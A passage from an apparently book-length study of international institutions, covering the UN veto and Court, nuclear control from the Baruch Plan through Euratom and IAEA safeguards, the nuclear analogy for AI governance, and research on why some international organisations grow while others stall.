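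Specialised agencies do much of the UN system's other work, from health to civil aviation. Governments had begun to create several of them before the San Francisco conference, under separate treaties and with their own members, so the veto does not apply in them. The Assembly can set up advisory bodies, such as the scientific panel on AI it created in 2025, but it cannot make laws or levy taxes. The UN has grown mainly where states volunteer or where none of the five permanent members objects.

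### The Court and the talks on reform

The International Court of Justice has not acquired the kind of authority that the EU's Court built up through national judges. It can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do so for a single dispute, in a treaty, or by a general declaration under the optional clause. Many smaller countries wanted compulsory jurisdiction in 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union opposed it.

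About 75 of the 193 UN members have made a declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, many with large exceptions. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand took it to the Court over its nuclear tests. The United States announced its withdrawal in 1985, during a case brought by Nicaragua. After the Court ruled against the United States in 1986, Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

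Governments have enlarged the Security Council only once. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified the change by 1965. The newly independent countries had become numerous enough that the permanent members had reason to seek their support, and the five gave up little because the amendment left their vetoes intact.

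Formal talks on another enlargement have continued since 2009. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan support one another's claims to permanent seats. Italy, Pakistan and several other countries oppose new permanent seats and want more elected ones. African governments want at least two permanent seats for their continent, with the veto for as long as any other member has it. In 2024 the United States backed two permanent African seats without the veto. An amendment would need 129 votes in the Assembly, and the talks have not produced a text that could win those votes and also satisfy the five permanent members. Members widely agree that the Council is out of date, but Pakistan would lose standing if India gained a permanent seat, as would Italy if Germany gained one.

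Smaller steps are easier because they don't require amending the UN Charter. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, so that the government that used it has to explain itself. France and Mexico have asked the permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, but Russia, China and the United States have not agreed.

### The UN beside the EU

The table compares the UN with the European communities that became the EU.

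| | Europe | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Six neighbours, including the defeated countries | The wartime allies, led by three much stronger than the rest |
| Entry | European democracies that adopt the acquis | Almost any state that accepts the Charter |
| First task | Coal and steel | Peace and security everywhere |
| Vetoes | At first few in coal and steel, more in the general market, then fewer over time | Five, held permanently |
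| Enforcement | Mostly national courts | Member governments |
| Treaty change | Every member must ratify | Two-thirds must ratify, including the five |

France, West Germany and Italy each had between 40 and about 50 million people when they helped found the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, so none of the three could expect to rule the others. They were also settling a conflict among themselves, and West Germany gained equality by joining. The UN's founders, by contrast, organised the peace against their former enemies. Italy could not join the UN until 1955, Japan until 1956 and the two German states until 1973. The Charter names the permanent members of the Security Council, so the list still reflects who won the war, whereas the EU updates its members' voting weights every year as their populations change.

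Because the EU was selective about its members, it had an influence over applicants that the UN lacked. A government that wanted to join the EU had to reform its courts first, while the UN admitted dictatorships and democracies alike. The UN could hardly have been selective and still included both sides in the Cold War. But this left its members with much less in common than the EU's, and they could not rely on one another's judges to apply common rules.

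The High Authority could fine a steel firm without any government's permission, although its powers covered only coal and steel. The Security Council can in principle respond to any threat to peace, but any one permanent member can veto action. Europeans could try out majority decisions where a bad outcome would cost them some money, while the great powers at the UN would have had to start with decisions about war. The same six governments that pooled coal and steel failed to pool their armies in 1954, so the difference between Europe and the UN owes a good deal to the subject being decided, as well as to who the members were. Similarly, France accepts being outvoted in the EU on farm imports, but it has never given the EU its permanent seat on the Security Council.

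The UN Charter is hard to amend, but the EU treaties are formally harder to change, since any of the 27 members can refuse, and governments have still changed them several times. The difference depends more on what each government gets in return for giving up a veto. When the twelve members gave up many of their vetoes in the Single European Act, each was also freed from the vetoes of the other eleven. At the UN, 188 states have no veto to trade. The five permanent members could all give up theirs, but each would then risk a majority decision about its own wars.

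### For and against the veto

The best argument for the veto is the League's record. All five permanent members have stayed in the UN since 1945, through the Cold War and many smaller disputes. The Soviet Union did boycott the Council for several months in 1950 because the other members would not give China's seat to the new communist government. The Council used its absence to authorise the defence of South Korea, and the Soviet delegate came back in August. France's empty chair in 1965 caused much more trouble because the other five members of the European Community would not go on without France.

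The veto also keeps the UN from ordering a war it could not safely fight. Connally said in 1946 that a decision against the determined opposition of a permanent member would mean war, and his argument became more convincing once all five permanent members had nuclear weapons. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed a resolution requiring it to withdraw. Without the veto, the Council could have passed the resolution, but nobody would have sent a UN army to fight Russia. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but Russia continued it.

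This argument is weaker for measures short of force. A veto can also block an arms embargo, an investigation, the admission of a member or the choice of a secretary-general. The legal scholar Jennifer Trahan, whom James quotes, blames vetoes and the threat of them for much of the Council's failure to respond to mass atrocities. Russia repeatedly used its veto to protect the Syrian government, and the United States vetoed several resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza. Neither case required the Council to choose between obeying the veto and starting a world war.

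The great powers would probably have joined even with a narrower veto. The Soviet Union gave up its claim to vote on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, then its claim to veto discussion, and still joined. James thinks the United States might have accepted less, as long as decisions needed a large majority in a Council full of friendly states. Neither government would probably have joined without a veto over the use of force, but the smaller states lacked the votes to pass Evatt's narrower version, so they never learned whether the great powers would have refused to join under it.

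## Nuclear energy: the Baruch Plan, Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency

The delegates at San Francisco signed the UN Charter six weeks before the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and hardly any of them knew about the weapon. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission to work out how the world could use atomic energy without building atomic bombs. Its members were the eleven countries on the Security Council and Canada. At Soviet insistence, it answered to the Security Council, where each permanent member had a veto.

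The task was hard because a power station and a bomb start from the same materials. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% to make fuel for most reactors, and the same machines can raise it further, usually to about 90%, for a bomb. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate for use in weapons.

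### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The American plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, then the deputy secretary of state. The committee left most of the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company. Another consultant, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical firms. After seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that a world body own the dangerous parts of the industry.

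Acheson's committee thought there was "little hope" of security in a simpler plan, under which every country would promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. One difficulty, as The Spectator (1946) pointed out, was that inspectors would not always know what to look for. They would also have to judge what a government intended to do with a plant that could serve civilian or military purposes.

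Under the consultants' plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own and run the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made material fit for weapons. It would also do the research on explosives. Countries and firms could run power stations and make medical products under its licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any government mining or enriching uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, traces the focus on uranium to Oppenheimer's belief that control could not depend on secrecy.

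The consultants also planned for the system's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that if governments seized the plants on their territory, none would have a large head start. The consultants expected the Authority to "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which is not possible.

The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, starting with raw materials and ending with the bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year effort by one year. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

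### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN, but Baruch insisted on changing it first. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he left mining and refining to private industry and asked for an early survey of every country's uranium. His largest change was to add punishment for violations. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the consultants had deliberately left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

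On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He wanted swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the agreement, with no veto to protect it. Evatt, who had lost his own campaign against the veto a year earlier, cabled that passage home to Australia (*312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). The United States also offered to destroy its bombs, but only once control was assured (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

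Acheson and others thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, and to go to war if necessary, whatever happened in the Security Council. But the Soviet government expected American allies to dominate any world authority, and Baruch was asking it to give up the protection it had won at Yalta sixteen months earlier.

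Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet plan five days after Baruch's speech. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

The main dispute was over who would act first. Baruch wanted controls before disarmament, and Gromyko wanted the reverse. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the Soviet Union to a card player whose only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

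The Soviet position did move a little. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives this account from Stalin's papers. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Security Council asked for more work, and the Soviet Union vetoed the results in June 1948. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

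### Whether any version could have passed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for so many reasons that removing one or two would not have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build an atomic bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep their own bombs, because the wartime army was going home and they expected the Soviet Union to need many years to catch up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bomber crews where the Soviet plants were.

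Historians disagree about how sincere the offer was. Shane Maddock thinks Baruch may have designed his plan as propaganda, while others think he was protecting American interests in case the Soviet Union cheated. The consultants, at least, seem to have believed in their version. Vladislav Zubok speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and that Stalin expected Truman to keep his too.

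Gromyko's judgement is persuasive for the version Baruch presented. Dropping the demand about the veto would have removed one Soviet objection but would not have ended the Soviet bomb programme. West Germany had little to lose by pooling its coal and steel, whereas in 1946 the United States would have given up a weapon it already had and the Soviet Union one it was determined to build. In *The International Dimension*, Bess (2022) counts the American proposal among several bold efforts that stumbled because every nation still fends for itself.

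### Euratom

After the plan for a European army failed, Jean Monnet hoped that atomic energy could bring European countries together instead. The industry was new, so it had few established firms to protect, and building it separately in six countries looked wasteful. The Suez crisis of 1956 then made Europeans anxious about their oil supply. Three experts advised the six governments to aim for 15,000 megawatts of nuclear power within ten years. In March 1957, the governments signed the treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, on the same day as the treaty creating the general common market.

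On paper, Euratom's powers come closest to what the consultants of 1946 wanted. The Community legally owns all the plutonium and enriched uranium in civil use on its territory, but whoever properly holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, so the Community's ownership makes little difference to a power company. A Supply Agency has first option on ores and nuclear fuel produced in the Community and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. These powers were meant to give every country fair access in a shortage.

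The inspectors have more practical power. They check that firms use nuclear material only as declared, and can go at any time to any place that holds it. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can get an order from the Court of Justice. The Commission can also punish firms directly, for example by taking away their material. In 1990 it put a German fuel factory under outside administration for four months after the factory shipped enriched uranium to the United States by mistake.

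France had already begun work towards a bomb and would not accept a treaty that stopped it from building one. Euratom therefore neither inspects nor owns material once it enters military use. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Running a common industry under common control would have been very hard while one member kept part of its own industry secret.

Governments also preferred to spend money on their own reactor designs and manufacturers. France wanted a joint enrichment plant, but the United States was selling enriched uranium cheaply, so the other five had little reason to help pay for one, and France built its own. The fuel shortage never came, and cheap oil made nuclear power less urgent. The Supply Agency soon let power companies negotiate their own contracts and submit them for approval. France ignored the Agency for several years, arguing that the rules had lapsed,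 until the Court ruled against it in 1971. The High Authority had also been expected to gain importance from a shortage that never came.

Euratom still exists as a separate legal community, although it has shared its institutions with the rest of the EU since 1967. Its inspectors check civil nuclear material in all 27 countries, including France. It also sets radiation standards and pays for research, much of it on fusion. The Supply Agency still signs fuel contracts, and since 2022 it has pressed power companies with Soviet-designed reactors to find suppliers outside Russia. The common nuclear industry Monnet wanted never appeared, but the inspectors kept their powers, perhaps because they rarely interfered with what governments wanted to do.

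### The IAEA's bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower tried a less demanding global approach. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would lend it for peaceful use. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) treats this programme, Atoms for Peace, as the origin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957. The planned uranium bank never became important, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly.

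Under the bargain that survived, a country that wanted foreign reactors or fuel accepted inspections, called safeguards, to show that it was not using them for weapons. At first these covered only the plant or material the country had received, so it could build another reactor itself and keep inspectors out. Canada had even supplied India with a reactor in the 1950s without IAEA inspections, in return for a promise of peaceful use. India used plutonium from that reactor in a test explosion in 1974, and the main exporters responded by agreeing on common conditions for nuclear sales.

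The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, made the inspections much broader. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In return, they could develop civil nuclear energy with help from other countries. The treaty exempted the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) from both obligations, but they promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons.

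Euratom's members without nuclear weapons did not want two sets of inspectors doing the same work. In 1973 they agreed that the IAEA would check and use Euratom's findings.

Safeguards work largely like a bank audit. For each plant, the inspectors calculate

*M* = *B* + *A* − *R* − *E*

where *B* is the stock of material at the beginning of the period, *A* is what the plant has added, *R* is what it has removed and *E* is the stock at the end. *M* is the material unaccounted for. It should be close to zero, but no plant can measure its material perfectly. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount from which a country might make a bomb. A large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1%, could have 80 kg in doubt, ten times the amount for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras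 and surprise visits.

### Iraq's hidden programme

An audit of declared material cannot reveal material that a government never declared. IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq's main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and reported nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to open everything to inspection. Inspectors found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

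The agency's powers grew because of this failure, much as bank supervision in the euro area grew after banks failed. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could ask to inspect places a country had not declared. The agency also began to use satellite images and intelligence from member governments. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it must report on their uranium mines, their research and their manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can arrive at 24 hours' notice, or less in some cases, and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that show what a plant has been making.

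More than 140 countries now apply the protocol, but each had to agree to it. Joining the agency commits a country to much less, which helps explain why so many countries have joined. Its members include countries with nuclear weapons, countries without them and countries with no nuclear industry. In late 2024, Grossi welcomed the Cook Islands as the 179th member (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*).

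### North Korea and Iran

North Korea shows that finding a violation may change little. In 1992 IAEA inspectors concluded from their samples that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It refused a special inspection the next year, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors have been absent since 2009, and the agency now follows the programme mainly by satellite. *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) cites the agency's findings of expanded enrichment at Kangson and a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but Russia has a veto there and its officials call North Korea's disarmament a "closed issue".

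Iran is still a member of the NPT. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency that it had another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

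According to the IAEA (2026), the agency has also lost track of 440 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%. At that level, it would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the agency uses as its measure for one bomb. The IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran in February 2026, when another war began, and has since resumed them only at the Bushehr power station. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Bushehr was still the only place inspected in the quarter before the board met in November.

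Iran's ambassador argued that blaming his country for the disruption to inspections reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The attacks interrupted the inspections, but Iran has kept them from resuming at the bombed sites. Four Western governments say that no technical obstacle remains.

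The attacks may also damage the bargain with other countries. A government that opens its nuclear sites expects to be safer or at least better supplied, but Iran's inspected plants were among those bombed. However, Iran had hidden parts of its programme for years, so its experience may not worry governments that have nothing to hide.

### Why inspection spread and ownership did not

| | Baruch Plan | Euratom | IAEA |
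|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of dangerous material | World authority | The Community, in civil use only | States and firms |
| Countries with bombs | Would give them up last | Military material exempt | Five exempt under the NPT |
| Main penalty | Punishment without a veto | Penalties on firms, with court backing | Report to the Security Council |
| Result | Never adopted | Inspections, but no common industry | Near-worldwide inspections |

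Countries accepted inspection partly because they needed a supplier. In the 1950s and 1960s, a government that wanted a reactor usually had to buy the technology or fuel from one of a few countries, which could insist on safeguards as a condition of sale. This leverage resembled the EU's over candidate countries, but it weakened once a buyer could make its own fuel. North Korea and Iran, for example, both learned to enrich uranium with help from a black market run by a Pakistani engineer.

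Inspectors could also count nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are physical, fairly rare and detectable in minute traces, and the plants that process them are expensive. This made a promise not to misuse the material easier to believe, as Moravcsik's theory requires. However, counting works much better at declared plants than at secret ones.

The exemptions for countries that already had bombs may have mattered most. The Baruch Plan asked the United States to disarm eventually and the Soviet Union never to arm. The NPT let both keep their arsenals and restrained everyone else, much as the UN Charter gave five countries vetoes. The bargain is unequal, and countries without bombs have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise on disarmament. But the superpowers had no interest in inspections that applied fully to themselves, and France would not have joined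 Euratom without an exemption either.

### The nuclear analogy and its critics

People who want international control of advanced AI often cite this history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it and found that they often use the IAEA as a model for a world AI agency. Many scholars object that the technologies are too different. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is much harder to detect and count than uranium. Governments also agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Other scholars point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement.

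Zaidi and Dafoe favour studying the comparison but raise several of the same objections. They also warn that 1946 is a single case, in which one shock could have changed the outcome. One contrast they draw, between secret nuclear work and largely open AI research, has weakened since 2021 because leading AI companies now publish much less about how they build their models.

Their point about military value is harder to dismiss. Once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 work Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. If the leading AI powers never reach a similar position, they may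 never see a good moment to agree on limits. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues draw on this to warn that rivals are unlikely to think an agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a policy cannot be copied. Nuclear history offers ideas about deterrence and stability, shows which approaches are likely to fail, and is a reminder that governments once seriously discussed giving a world body control of their most powerful technology. This is a reasonable case for studying the history, but not evidence that an IAEA for AI would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on its precedents, similarly warns that past agreements show that a measure can be adopted, not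 that it will work.

AI's closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced computer chip, a physical product made by a small number of manufacturers. Mauricio Baker thinks that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying compliance with nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. But chips do not emit radiation, and anyone can copy a finished model without the chips that trained it. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb also changes little from year to year, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep lowering its computing-power threshold, which would give it more chip owners to watch each time.

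## What other international organisations show about growth

The International Atomic Energy Agency has about 180 members but still deals only with nuclear matters, while the EU has 27 members and has taken on nearly every subject a national government handles. Anyone who studied only the EU could credit its growth to almost any of its advantages, such as a strong court or a rich member willing to pay. Other groups of countries have had some of the same advantages, and most of them have grown much less.

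### Scale against community

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, attribute the difference to a trade-off between scale and community. Disease control and weather forecasting get cheaper or work better as more countries take part. But people care who governs them, and they accept joint rule more easily with people they have something in common with. As an organisation admits more countries, its members usually have less in common.

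The loss is greatest when an organisation has few members. The Nordic Council would become much more varied if its five members admitted Estonia, while a body with 150 members changes little with its 151st. Founders therefore have reason to choose one of two extremes: a general-purpose organisation, with an open-ended mission and a few similar members, or a task-specific one, with one defined job and room for any state the problem affects. ("General-purpose" here is unrelated to general-purpose AI.) The EU's treaties refer to "an ever closer union", and one article lets governments act unanimously where the treaties omit a power they need. The North American Free Trade Agreement, by contrast, listed the trade barriers it was meant to remove.

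Hooghe and her co-authors tested this on 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010. They sorted the organisations by the wording of their founding documents and counted how many of 25 policy fields each one handled.

| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 32 | 44 |
| Median number of members | 10 | 110 |
| New members per year, on average | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Policy fields added by 2010, on average | 6.2 | about 1 |
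| Can admit a member without unanimity | 4 | 31 |

Elsewhere the book gives the median for task-specific organisations as 97, which does not affect the argument. Only four of the 76 organisations had between 56 and 148 members, including the whaling commission and the International Criminal Court, which many states have refused to join.

The EU is an extreme case. It went from 4 policy fields to 24, according to Hooghe, Lenz and Marks's *Online appendix for “A Theory of International Organization”* (2019). But leaving it out would lower the average for general-purpose organisations only from 6.2 to about 5.8, so taking on new work is not unique to Europe.

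### What the correlation can show

There is no survey of whom people in every country feel close to, so the researchers measured community by similarity. They scored each organisation on how far its members shared a religion, a culture, a region, a type of political regime and a legal tradition, then combined the five scores into one. Organisations with higher combined scores tend to have fewer members, with a correlation of −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

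Part of that is arithmetic, because 190 member countries could not all share a religion or a region, whatever their peoples felt about one another. It is more informative that similar countries write more open-ended treaties. An increase of one standard deviation in the community score multiplies the odds of such a treaty by more than four, and each of the five similarities has some effect on its own.

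Hooghe and colleagues also tried a measure that does not depend on similarity. They gave an organisation a score if at least two-thirds of its founders had once belonged to the same federation or colonial empire, and let the score fade with time:

*h* = e^(−*t*/25)

Here *t* is the number of years between the end of those ties and the founding of the organisation. The score falls to 0.37 after 25 years. This measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how open-ended the treaties were.

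This evidence does not prove that community causes growth. Governments that hope to cooperate widely will probably choose similar partners and write a loose treaty, and they may later add policy fields because they always planned to. Hooghe and colleagues accept that founders make these choices together, so it makes little sense to ask which came first. Trade is another serious explanation for growth. In a model with both, a standard increase in an organisation's involvement in trade is associated with about 0.8 more policy fields, compared with about 0.7 for the same increase in community and 2.4 for an open-ended treaty.

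The sample is also limited to organisations with a standing administration. It includes some that later dissolved, such as the Soviet trading bloc Comecon, but not the European army or the Baruch Plan, which never had a staff. The figures can therefore show how established bodies grow, but they provide little evidence about how likely a proposed body is to be established. Hooghe and colleagues add that their whole study is in a sense a single case, the order after the Second World War, with American dominance and no war between the great powers.

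The United Nations fits the theory worst. Given how little its members have in common, the model puts the chance of an open-ended charter at 13%, yet the UN has one. The UN got both breadth and scale by giving five members a veto over its strongest powers, which could explain the exception, but a theory becomes harder to refute if it allows for such exceptions afterwards.

### When states give up the veto

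In these data, the number of members predicts majority voting much better than how similar the members are, and similar countries are not the most willing to outvote one another. Hooghe and Marks had already found that size was the better predictor for 72 organisations in 2010. They looked at six kinds of decision, including budgets, new members and treaty changes. An organisation with three to six members typically required unanimity for all six, while a worldwide one did not require it for at least two or three.

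The likely reason is deadlock. Suppose each government independently has a 2% chance of blocking any given proposal. With *n* members, the chance that nobody blocks it is 0.98ⁿ, which is 89% for six members, 58% for 27 and 2% for 190.

Founders seem to choose voting rules with future growth in mind. An organisation's size in 2010 predicts its original voting rules better than its original size does. But the voting rules could also affect growth, since a body that can admit members by majority will find it easier to grow.

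In 2010, organisations with more policy fields had more vetoes. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which handled about 20 fields, decided everything by consensus, while the Universal Postal Union voted by majority on its budget. Yet when Hooghe and colleagues followed the 76 organisations over time, they found that each one tended to pool more authority as it took on more fields. These findings can both be true if broad organisations start with many vetoes and give up a few as their work grows. The change is small, since each new field goes with an increase in pooling of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average general-purpose organisation would therefore have moved by about 0.06.

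Public anger hinders pooling. Member states gave up fewer vetoes in organisations that attracted more protest, as measured by newspaper reports of protesters. An organisation whose main job belongs to the core powers of the state, such as defence or policing, also scores 0.13 lower on pooling than one with a single job in a field like trade or transport. The gap closes only when the organisation with the core state job handles 17 fields or more. This fits the French deputies' refusal of a common army in 1954 and suggests that their reluctance was not unusual.

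### Whether the members must be democracies

Scholars have long expected democracies to accept more outside authority than dictatorships do. An elected government may want to bind its successors, and it can be outvoted in an international organisation without fear of being overthrown. Most studies have not found this difference. One of them, covering about 400 founding treaties, concluded that authoritarian governments set up their organisations much as other governments do.

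Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, think these studies went wrong by mixing general-purpose and task-specific organisations. They followed 40 organisations from 1950 to 2019 and compared each with itself as its members became more or less democratic. General-purpose organisations tended to have more majority voting, and to give more access to outside groups such as charities and firms, when their members were more democratic. Delegation also tended to be greater, but that result was less certain. Tallberg and Vikberg found no such relationship in task-specific organisations.

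Tallberg and Vikberg argue that a dictator can accept majority votes on postal rates because a postal union will not go on to press for elections, whereas a general-purpose organisation might. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS after it pressed them to hold elections. Only 17 of the 40 organisations in the sample were general-purpose, but the result held when Tallberg and Vikberg extended the sample to 74.

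Democratic decline would then do the most harm to the broad regional bodies, though it may not have gone far enough yet for the harm to show. Debre and Sommerer, in *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International Organization Membership*, studied 73 organisations up to 2020 and found that the memberships of many had not become broadly more autocratic.

### Three regional attempts

Statistics of this kind cannot explain why a particular organisation stalled. Mattli (1999), in *The Logic of Regional Integration*, compared attempts at integration in Europe, the Americas and Asia, some from the nineteenth century, and asked why so many had failed. He gives two main conditions for success. Firms must stand to gain from a larger market, so that they press for one, and a leading state must be able and willing to steer the common rules and compensate the losers. Institutions that monitor and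 enforce promises also help, although Mattli considers them less essential.

Europe had all of these, with Germany as the largest contributor to the common budget. Prussia played a similar role in the German customs union of the 1830s by giving smaller states a generous share of the revenue.

The larger samples support Mattli only in part. Among 34 organisations that deal with trade, Hooghe and colleagues found that those with one dominant member tended to cover more policy fields and have more majority voting, but the link with policy fields appeared only after they adjusted for other differences. After the same adjustments, existing trade among members made no difference. Mattli could answer that current trade is a poor measure of what firms might gain from a market that does not exist yet.

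When Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania founded the East African Community in 1967, they had more in common than France and Germany had in 1951. Under British rule they had shared a currency, a railway, an airline and a postal service. The Community would score 0.85 for historical ties under the formula above, because it was founded four years after Kenya's independence.

Kenya had most of the factories, however, and so most of the gains. The treaty let Uganda and Tanzania tax some Kenyan goods and promised each of them nearly 39% of the lending from a common development bank, against 22.5% for Kenya. This was too little to satisfy them, and Kenya was not rich enough to offer much more. The three presidents had to agree on the main decisions. After Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused to meet him, and the three never met again. In early 1977 the joint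 airline broke up and Tanzania closed its border with Kenya. By July the Community had no budget, and it ceased to function.

The collapse fits Mattli's conditions well, since the gains were uneven and nobody could pay to even them out. But Uganda and Tanzania were at war the next year, and a richer Kenya might not have saved an organisation whose members were about to fight. The case also suggests that shared history is not enough to hold such an organisation together. The same countries founded a new Community in 1999, and in its treaty they attributed the old one's failure to weak political will, little involvement of private business and the unequal sharing of benefits.

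The new Community has a court that individuals can use, and it has grown to eight members. O'Reilly (2019), in *Agency, Ideas and Institutions*, regards it as something of a success compared with the rest of Africa, where governments promise integration more often than they carry it out. The Community still has no rich member to fund it, though foreign donors have covered a good part of its budget.

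Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded Mercosur, their common market, in 1991, and trade among them roughly quadrupled by 1997. Then Brazil devalued its currency in January 1999, Argentina put up barriers against the cheaper Brazilian goods, and by 2002 trade within the bloc had fallen by about half. Nobody could make either government keep its promises, because Mercosur decides by consensus, most of its rules bind only after each country has adopted them, and governments have seldom used its arbitration panels.

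Brazil has more than two-thirds of Mercosur's population and is its obvious leader, but for years it was reluctant to pay. Since the mid-2000s it has provided 70% of a fund for poorer regions, but the whole fund is worth only about $100 million a year, which is very little for an economy of Brazil's size. Mercosur has still fared better than East Africa's bloc. It has survived and negotiated its trade agreement with the EU as a bloc, but it has stagnated without a generous leader or real enforcement.

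Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela went furthest in copying Europe. Their Andean court, which opened in 1984, answers questions from national judges as the Court of Justice in Luxembourg does, and it declared early on that Andean law prevails over national law. If good design were enough, the Andean court should have grown in a similar way to the European one.

Karen Alter and another American legal scholar, Laurence Helfer, found that the Andean court became one of the busiest international courts, but that more than nine-tenths of the questions it received concerned trademarks, patents and other intellectual property. In that field, national agencies had taken up the Andean rules and wanted consistent guidance on applying them. In other fields, few lawyers invoked Andean law and few judges asked about it. Governments broke their tariff promises without much fear of a lawsuit,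 and Venezuela left the Andean Community in 2006. The comparison with Europe is imperfect because the Andean countries also traded much less with one another than the Europeans did. Still, it is good evidence that the European court's power came from the people who used it as well as from the treaty.

### The conditions case by case

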